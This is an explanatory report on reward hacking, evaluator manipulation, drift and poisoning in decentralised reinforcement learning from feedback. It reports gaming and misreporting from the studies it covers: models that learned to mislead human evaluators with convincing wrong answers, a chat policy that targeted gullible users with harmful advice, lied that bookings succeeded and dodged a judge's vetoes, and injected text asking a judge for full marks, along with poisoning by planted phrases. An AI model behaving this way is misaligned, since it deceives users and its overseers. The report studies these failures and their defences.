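# Reward hacking and evaluator manipulation in decentralised reinforcement learning from feedback

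## How feedback becomes a training reward, and how training is split among many machines

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on scores. The model writes answers to prompts, an evaluator grades the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to write more answers like those that scored well. Developers apply it after pre-training, the longer first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. They have used it to make chat models follow instructions and, more recently, to make "reasoning" models work through mathematics and programming problems at length.

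Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a model to earn higher scores. Whether this also improves the model's work depends on how closely the scores track the quality of that work. A model can learn to score higher without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. In decentralised reinforcement learning, machines that no single party controls write the answers, grade them or update the model. A flaw in the grading can then spread from one participant to another, and a participant can also introduce one deliberately. How far a flaw spreads depends on how grades change the model and on which participants write, grade and update.

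### How a policy learns from a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next token given the prompt and the text so far. A completion, which some papers call a "rollout", is one full output for a prompt. The evaluator gives each completion a number called the reward.

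In each round of training, the system draws a batch of prompts and samples several completions for each, which the evaluator scores. An optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly, so that the tokens in high-scoring completions become more probable in the same context and those in low-scoring completions less probable. The next round starts from the changed model.

The policy learns by trial and error, from its own attempts or, in some decentralised systems, from attempts by other machines. It does not need worked solutions to copy, so the reward is the only thing in the training loop that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

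### People, judges and verifiers

The oldest source of rewards for language models is human opinion. People are too slow to grade the many completions a training run produces, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect a limited set of comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers rank several completions of one instruction from best to worst.

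To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for completion $y$ of prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two completions have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half. A 1-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring completion to 0.73, and a 2-point lead raises it to 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the completion the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen completion 1 point higher, this loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected completion 1 point higher, the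 loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also does not distinguish disagreement between labellers from uncertainty within each one. If 70% of the comparisons favour one completion over another, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.85 points, whether every labeller wavers or 30% of them consistently prefer the other completion. This matters when many parties pool their preferences.

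An LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to grade completions, replaces the person in the comparison as well. In Wu and colleagues' version, the developer gives ChatGPT an instruction and two completions and records which one it selects. A prompted judge uses criteria written in ordinary language, so the developer can change the standard by editing the prompt, whereas changing a reward model's standard requires new comparisons and more training.

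When a task has a checkable answer, developers can use a verifier, a fixed program that tests the completion. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained with help from outside contributors' machines. The 285,000 tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems, where a program compared the final answer with a known one, and 26,000 programming problems, where it ran the code against unit tests. A correct completion earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Code that passed only some of its tests also earned 0, because the team expected partial credit to encourage tricks such as memorising the public test cases.

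Rewards can have several terms. INTELLECT-2 also asked the policy to think for a stated number of tokens, and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which the completion missed that target. A miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. In the two main runs, the reward for correctness rose substantially, but the length penalty fell only slowly, and the finished model did not keep to the stated number of tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the runs may have been too short or the weight on length too low.

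A verifier's verdict depends only on what it checks. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi trained a model to answer biomedical questions using a search tool, and counted an attempt as a success if the reference answer appeared in the model's final answer. A correct answer from memory earned the same reward as one found by searching and took fewer turns. In an early run, the model almost stopped searching. Miahi restored the searching without changing the check, by adjusting the mix of questions so that 75% needed a lookup and by changing how the loss treated long attempts.

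### From rewards to weight changes

A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard the optimiser should push. Earning 1 on a question that the policy always gets right is no news, while earning 1 on a question it nearly always fails is worth learning from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which most of the decentralised systems below use in some form, deals with this by comparing completions of the same prompt with each other. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, give the formula. For a group of $G$ completions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of completion $i$ is

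$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation.

If 3 completions in a group of 12, the size Blagoev and colleagues used in their experiments, earn a reward of 1 and the other 9 earn 0, the mean reward is 3/12 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct completion gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and the optimiser pushes the probability of each correct completion up more strongly than it pushes the probability of each incorrect one down.

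If only one of the twelve had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.32. Training reinforces rare successes most strongly, whatever made them succeed. If all twelve earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. The INTELLECT-2 system therefore kept sampling until it had a full batch of completions with non-zero advantages.

The comparison also makes the advantage of one machine's completions depend on the completions from other machines. Suppose four nodes (participating machines) contribute three completions each to the group of twelve, and only the first node's three are correct. Each correct completion then has an advantage of 1.73. If the second node's three are also correct, six of the twelve succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantage of each correct completion drops to 1. The policy then learns less from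 the first node's completions, although they have not changed.

The advantage then enters the weight update. If we leave out some refinements that keep training stable, the update follows

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid p, a_{i,<t})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of completion $i$, $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in that completion, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage is indexed by completion but not by token, so the same number reinforces or discourages every token in a completion.

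If a completion reaches the right answer through a false equation and also contains an irrelevant sentence, both get the same 1.73 as the useful steps. This tends to average out over many prompts, because useless tokens appear as often in failures as in successes, but it does not when a flaw recurs in high-scoring completions. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the weakness of GRPO to this single number. They add that rewards for individual steps exist, but that these are also based on particular features and do not assess the meaning of every word.

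### Splitting the work

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. In ordinary data-parallel pre-training, the machines must keep exchanging large updates to the model, whereas machines that generate completions need only exchange a few strings of text per prompt. Generation also takes most of the computation. In INTELLECT-2, it took about 4.5 times as much as the weight updates.

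New weights take time to reach distant machines, so the completions those machines send back come from a slightly older policy. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to send out each 62-gigabyte set of weights, and trained on completions from two or more steps earlier. To test whether the delay did harm, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Its reward changed over training in the same way as it did without any delay.

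Systems differ in who generates completions, who scores them, who updates the weights, and whom the other participants have to trust. Three arrangements matter for the rest of this report.

INTELLECT-2 uses the trusted-trainer layout. A central cluster, run by the organisers, holds the policy and makes all the weight updates. Outside nodes download the current weights, generate 16 completions for each assigned prompt, and upload the results. They also do part of the scoring, running the code in the completions against its unit tests on the contributors' own machines. Validators, also run by the organisers, check the uploads before the trainer reads them. Templar Research's *grail-v0* uses the same layout, but its validators recompute the rewards of the completions they sample and compare them with what the contributor reported. In both systems, a contributor can affect the policy only through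 the completions and scores it submits.

The shared-completions layout has no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO). Each node keeps its own model and a set of questions with checkable answers. In every round, it answers some of the questions and broadcasts packages, each containing a question, the reference answer, the node's completions in plain text, and a description of how to check them. It then builds a training batch from its own completions and a sample of other nodes' packages, scores everything locally, and updates its model. Because the completions are shared as text, the models can differ in size and design. A receiving node converts the text into its own tokens and treats it as if its own policy had written it, however unlikely that policy was to do so.

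Each node in SAPO scores completions locally, so it doesn't have to rely on another node's reward. But the sender supplies the reference answer and the checking instructions. Local scoring therefore protects a node against false scores, but much less against questions sent with false answers or instructions. The receiver also chooses which packages to use. In Amico and colleagues' controlled experiments, each node discarded completions with zero advantage and then picked at random from the rest.

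In the federated-preference layout, participants contribute judgements but do not generate completions for the policy's training. In federated learning, data owners keep their data and send model updates to a server. Wu and colleagues apply this to human feedback because people may not want to share their private questions and preferences. Each client, such as a phone user, has a set of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the user preferred. The client trains a "binary selector", a small language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs A or B. It trains on each pair in both orders so that the selector cannot learn to favour a position.

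The server sends the current selector to a sample of clients, lets them train it on their own data for a while, and averages the weights that come back. If all clients count equally and $n$ of them take part in round $k$, the new selector is

$$\phi_{k+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\phi_k^{m}$$

where $\phi_k^{m}$ stands for the weights that client $m$ returns. After the last round the server uses the selector as its evaluator. It has its own language model write several responses to each of a set of prompts, asks the selector which response in each pair is better, and trains the language model on the answers.

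For that last step Wu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the labelled pairs to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. There is no numerical reward, but the selector acts as a reward model because every client's preferences reach the policy through it. The clients have to trust the server to do the averaging, and the server has to accept weights that come from data it cannot inspect.

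### Decentralised runs up to late 2026

The trusted-trainer layout has progressed furthest with large models. The INTELLECT-2 experiments ran over two weeks in 2025 and started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through a good deal of reinforcement learning. Each step used 4,096 completions, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The trained model scored slightly higher than the starting model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (78.8 against 76.6) and slightly lower on a test of following instructions (81.5 against 83.4). The run showed that outsiders' machines can supply the completions for a model of that size.

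Later runs of this kind used smaller models. Templar Research trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a live network that pays contributors, for 100 windows of about six minutes each. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 12.7% to 47.6%. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a test network. In July 2026 Miahi, who also wrote the account of grail-v0, reported a run on an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated the completions, and a single data-centre processor did the training. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63%. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, and the account does not describe the others as belonging to strangers, so this run is better evidence about distance and mixed hardware than about untrusted contributors.

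The shared-completions layout has had many more participants and much smaller models. Amico and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and found that sharing helped up to a point. They also drew on an open demonstration in which thousands of volunteers ran the company Gensyn's RL Swarm software on hardware that included ordinary MacBooks. The *RL Swarm* documentation suggests using a small open model of about 1.5 billion parameters, and describes nodes exchanging critiques as well as answers. The volunteers worked on reasoning puzzles at first, but according to the *RL Swarm* code repository, all nodes moved to writing and debugging code with a later release called CodeZero.

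Wu and colleagues' evidence on federated preferences comes from a simulation with no phone users. They split a public set of summary comparisons among 53 simulated clients, one for each paid labeller who had worked on it, and divided a collection of Reddit answers among 200 more, using likes as a proxy for preferences. The selectors had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 5 or 10 clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The results help show how averaging behaves when clients disagree, but they are weak evidence of how real participants would act.

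Decentralised pre-training has reached a larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model of 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by peers who could join and leave freely. *Agora* (2026) reports a model of 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributor nodes trained over 40 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts decentralised training far behind centralised training, but its list of models does not include Covenant-72B, and the largest model listed has 40 billion parameters. Pre-training has no evaluator because the target is the next token of an existing text, so participants can still send in bad updates but have no reward to hack.

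| Layout | What participants share | Who scores | Who updates the policy | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted trainer (INTELLECT-2, grail-v0) | Contributors send completions and rewards; the trainer sends out new weights | Contributors, subject to the validators' checks | The central trainer | The trainer and the validators |
| Shared completions (SAPO, RL Swarm) | Questions, reference answers, checking instructions and completions, all as text | Each node, for itself | Each node, for its own model | No central party, but each sender's questions and answers |
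| Federated preferences (Wu and colleagues' simulation) | Clients send selector weights; the server sends back the average | The averaged selector | The server | The server, and the other clients' updates |

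## Reward hacking, evaluator manipulation, drift and poisoning defined

When a bad completion earns a high reward, the organisers of a run have to work out why. The policy may have found a weakness in the grading, the grader may have changed, or a participant may have cheated. The terms for these failures overlap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, overoptimisation, specification gaming and reward tampering among the terms that researchers treat as synonyms for reward hacking or as closely related to it. Narrower definitions are more useful here because each cause needs a different fix.

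Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. A policy can learn such behaviour without planning to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well. This can happen without any change to the evaluator.

Evaluator manipulation is reward hacking that works by changing what the evaluator believes, prefers or reports. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward, from gaming, in which it exploits a reward function without changing it. An agent can tamper with the reward program, the feedback that trains that program, or the information the agent receives about the world.

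Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a "cognitive state" that can change from step to step and that the AI's actions can influence. In their toy example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also changes his tastes, so each later exposure gives +100. After three steps the total is +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises reward always influences him.

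Evaluator drift is a change over time in how an evaluator scores the same completion. Researchers in educational testing have long studied "rater drift" among human markers, and *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites a series of studies in which markers' characteristics changed between rounds of a test. An LLM judge drifts if its provider replaces the model behind the same interface, while a verifier drifts only if someone edits it.

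Drift and manipulation can be hard to distinguish because people's standards can depend on the completions they see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and reports that participants adapted their grading criteria to the outputs they saw. The change is manipulation if training reinforces certain completions because they shift the standard, and drift if the policy gains nothing from it. A second group of raters who grade only a fixed set of old completions could help tell the two apart. If their standard shifts in the same way, the policy probably did not cause the change.

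In poisoning, a participant deliberately inserts data, scores or updates to corrupt the trained model. Blagoev and colleagues assume attackers who know the reward function and the correct answers, and want to add a behaviour without lowering the model's reward. Such an attack does not change the evaluator, but sending false preferences to a shared reward model would change both the evaluator and the trained model.

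| Failure | Who or what causes it | Does anyone intend it? | Does the evaluator change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The policy, through training | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Evaluator manipulation | The policy, through training | Not necessarily | Yes: its beliefs, preferences or reports |
| Evaluator drift | Working conditions, experience, a new judge model | Usually not | Yes |
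| Poisoning | A participant | Yes | Only if the attack reaches it |

### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two rewards, a proxy that training uses and a "true" reward that captures what the designers want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

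$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Three of the robot's policies are enough to show the pattern:

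| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom count) | True reward (every room counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

No switch from one row to another raises the reward in one column and lowers it in the other. But if the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, the coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 in both columns. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5, so the proxy is now hackable.

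Policies that involve chance cause this trouble in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them values every policy equally or the two rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first possibility.)

The proof is short if policies can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Mix a policy that is best under both with one that is worst under both, in every proportion. Any other policy ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In the table, cleaning the kitchen ties with "always nothing" on the proxy and with "always the attic" on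 the true reward, and the coin toss lies halfway between. Each policy's two mixtures must therefore be the same, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score close to the best on the proxy. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions always exists. The stochastic case is the relevant one for language models because they sample their tokens, but the theorem covers every possible policy, and a real network can represent only some of them.

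The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a high true reward and a low proxy reward. That policy counts towards hackability even though no training run on dishes would reach it.

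*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a "base policy", which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which rules out absurd cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it still improves on the starting model.

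### Reward overoptimisation

Neither definition describes how true quality changes over a training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score was still rising, which they call overoptimisation.

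Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has disappeared by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and roughly the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before quality fell.

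Random error in the proxy alone would not produce this curve. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to completions unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

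Hackability is a fixed relation between two rewards, whereas overoptimisation happens in a particular run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as happening when more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. This can happen without hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. If the true score rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.6, the run has overoptimised but has still improved on its starting point.

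The problem also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that learn directly from preference pairs, using GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. Wu and colleagues' federated system uses a method of this kind in its final stage.

Gao and colleagues' gold model never changed, so their curves do not reflect drift. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could. The experiment also does not cover errors in the labels themselves, such as when people approved of a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

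### Five cases

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem with only "Let me work through this carefully", and an LLM judge marks the answer correct. This is reward hacking, and the judge has not changed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) argues that the risk depends on how often the policy produces such a reply as well as on the judge's weakness. The organisers need a better judge or a different reward, because rerunning the same judge on another node would probably return the same wrong score. If the reply instead told the judge to award full marks, and the judge did so, this would also be evaluator manipulation. The organisers would then also have to stop the judge from treating text inside a completion as an instruction.

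Running the evaluator again, as Templar Research's validators do, does catch a node that reports a reward of 1 for an answer the verifier would have scored 0, whatever the node's motive. The policy has not exploited the evaluator in this case. The false report is poisoning if the node wants to damage the model, fraud if it only wants to collect a payment, and a mistake if its test environment is broken. All three have the same effect on training, because the false 1 receives the same advantage as a real success would.

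Blagoev and colleagues show a completion that correctly works out a shopper's change as $200 but begins its reasoning with "All hail to the thief". If a node planted the phrase, this is poisoning rather than reward hacking, because the answer would have received the same reward without it. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, hackability requires the proxy reward to rise, but here it stays level while the true reward falls. Recomputing the reward or checking the final answer more strictly would not detect the phrase, because the answer is correct. A defence has to check the rest of the text or who sent it. Checking the sender eventually stops working, because honest nodes that have learned the phrase produce it themselves.

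Well-written replies that share a bias are harder to label. A model's replies about two competing products might be accurate and fluent but nearly always favour the same one. If the evaluator had an accidental bias towards that product and the policy learned to exploit it, this is reward hacking, and the evaluator needs correcting. If one participant submitted slanted replies or preferences on purpose, it is poisoning, and the organisers should remove that participant's contributions. If a participant deliberately exploited a bias that the evaluator already had, both labels fit and both repairs are necessary. Most of the people who gave feedback may also prefer the product. The text of the replies is the same in every case, so the organisers need records of where the completions and preferences came from.

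A shift in raters' standards over several months is drift, unless the policy's completions caused the shift and training reinforced those completions for causing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stressful work could shift many raters' standards in the same direction. They have not tested this hypothesis, but their model shows why more labels might not help. Suppose a rested rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 0.6 and a strained rater with probability 0.4. If strained raters supply 80% of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score B higher. More labels from the same mixture only make the estimate of 44% more precise.

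*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this problem. Raters could, for example, regrade the same completions at intervals. In testing research, *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* goes further and estimates how each marker's severity changes over time. A shift can also be an improvement. If raters have learned to spot mistakes they used to miss, the older labels are the ones that need correcting.

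### Whose intentions count

One might object that a policy cannot "hack" a reward that it earned exactly as specified. In Miahi's early run, the model almost stopped searching, but its answers still passed the check, which did not require a search. On this view, the policy correctly optimised a reward that the designers had specified badly.

The term "reward hacking" describes a mismatch between behaviour and intention. It does not assign blame, so the objection is right about blame but does not count against the term. Without intention as the standard, no written reward could be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour in which it matters whether the behaviour matched the intention. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made an error. Nobody calls this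 reward hacking, because the move helped the program win, as its designers wanted. The paper also separates policies that satisfy a badly written reward from policies that break the intended limits of their environment. Rewriting the reward would fix the first kind, while the second needs a more secure environment.

Judging by intention requires someone to say what the intention was, and even one person's preferences may not supply a stable "true reward". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two large sets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator routinely treated similar prompts inconsistently.

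When participants want different things, the definition can classify the same training result in different ways. For example, one client in a federated run may want brief replies while another wants detailed ones. Suppose training makes the replies longer and raises the shared reward. This is reward hacking if the first client's preferences are the true reward, but progress if the second client's are. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best under all the relevant reward functions. They developed the idea for one person whose preferences change over time, but it applies equally well to these two clients.

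The difficulty is smallest in the trusted-trainer layout, where the organisers set the reward and can treat their own intentions as the standard. In SAPO, each node's owner can judge their model by their own aims, but a completion that one owner considers good may teach another owner's model something that the other owner does not want. The difficulty is greatest in the federated-preference layout, because the averaged selector may not match any one client's wishes. An honest client with rare preferences and a saboteur who imitates one could send the server the same update. Only the saboteur's update is poisoning by definition, but the server cannot tell which it has received because it cannot observe intent.

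## How human evaluators are misled and how their standards shift

People can only reward what they notice. A rater who has three minutes to judge an answer about a long text will approve an answer that looks right in that time. A policy trained on those approvals learns to produce more such answers, whether or not they are right.

Let $c$ be the share of a policy's completions that are correct, $t$ the share of correct completions that raters approve, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong completions that they approve. The overall approval rate is

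$$A = ct + (1-c)f$$

Suppose half of a policy's completions are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. The policy could raise it to 70% by answering correctly three times out of four. It would earn the same reward if it still answered correctly only half the time but its mistakes became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them.

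A policy learns much of its persuasiveness from hard questions that it cannot answer, where only convincing mistakes can earn reward. Suppose all 12 completions in a GRPO group are wrong. With a perfect verifier, the policy would learn nothing from the group. If a rater mistakenly approves three, each gets an advantage of 1.73, just as three correct answers would. Training then reinforces whatever convinced the rater, perhaps a confident tone or an invented quotation.

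An RLHF reward model can repeat the raters' mistakes on completions nobody has read. It also makes mistakes of its own, which people might easily spot. A policy could therefore learn to exploit these mistakes without getting better at fooling people.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect carries over to people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

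For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on general chat preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In a pilot study for the programming task, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem.

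The team then hired 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 university students for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and did not know whether a completion came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
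| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

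If correctness stayed exactly level, the formula for approval implies that nearly all of the extra error in the programming task came from approving wrong programs. Under the same assumption, with the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved wrong answers in about 11 more cases per hundred and correct ones in about 5 fewer. Both the correct and the wrong answers from that policy seem to have become harder to judge.

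Wen and colleagues also tested other explanations. The evaluators had not reduced their effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three cases, so the result was not driven by a few gullible people. When the team trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often, which points to the original reward as the cause.

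The evaluators' comments help explain how they went wrong. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of these. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

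The policies learned from proxies for human judgement, yet they misled these evaluators, who had taken no part in the training, so the effect was not specific to one reward model. But the models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ a lot in other settings. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

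### Targeting the users who are easy to please

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge a completion, but a chatbot may have access to a user's earlier conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each iteration, they collected conversations and trained the policy towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

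The conversations covered therapy-like talk, political questions, advice about risky decisions, and bookings where the tool failed without the user seeing the error. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to produce such replies within a few iterations, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged a user to take heroin before a stressful evening and told others that their failed bookings had succeeded.

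Most real people would not reward such advice. In another experiment, on therapy-like talk, only 2% of users did, and the policy's context included notes on each user's character. The policy learned to behave harmfully towards that 2% and normally towards everyone else. The team tested it with the same message from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, changing only the notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the policy offered to help him with his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame.

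A policy can learn to target vulnerable users with harmful replies even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose a harmful reply gains 1 point of reward from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point from anyone else. Giving such replies to everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving them only to vulnerable users changes it by +0.02. The gain shrinks if there are fewer vulnerable users but never turns negative, provided the policy can tell the users apart. GRPO compares completions only with others for the same prompt, so the rarity of vulnerable users would not make its updates weaker in their conversations.

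One of the two kinds of remedy that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the policy's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the developers would have had more reason to trust a model that was still harmful. Even without this data, the policy that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

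The other remedy was an LLM judge that vetoed harmful conversations before the policy could train on them. The four versions tested included one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the policy from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. It warned one user who was considering a film festival that subtitles can be tiring. This kind of harm was much harder for the judge to detect.

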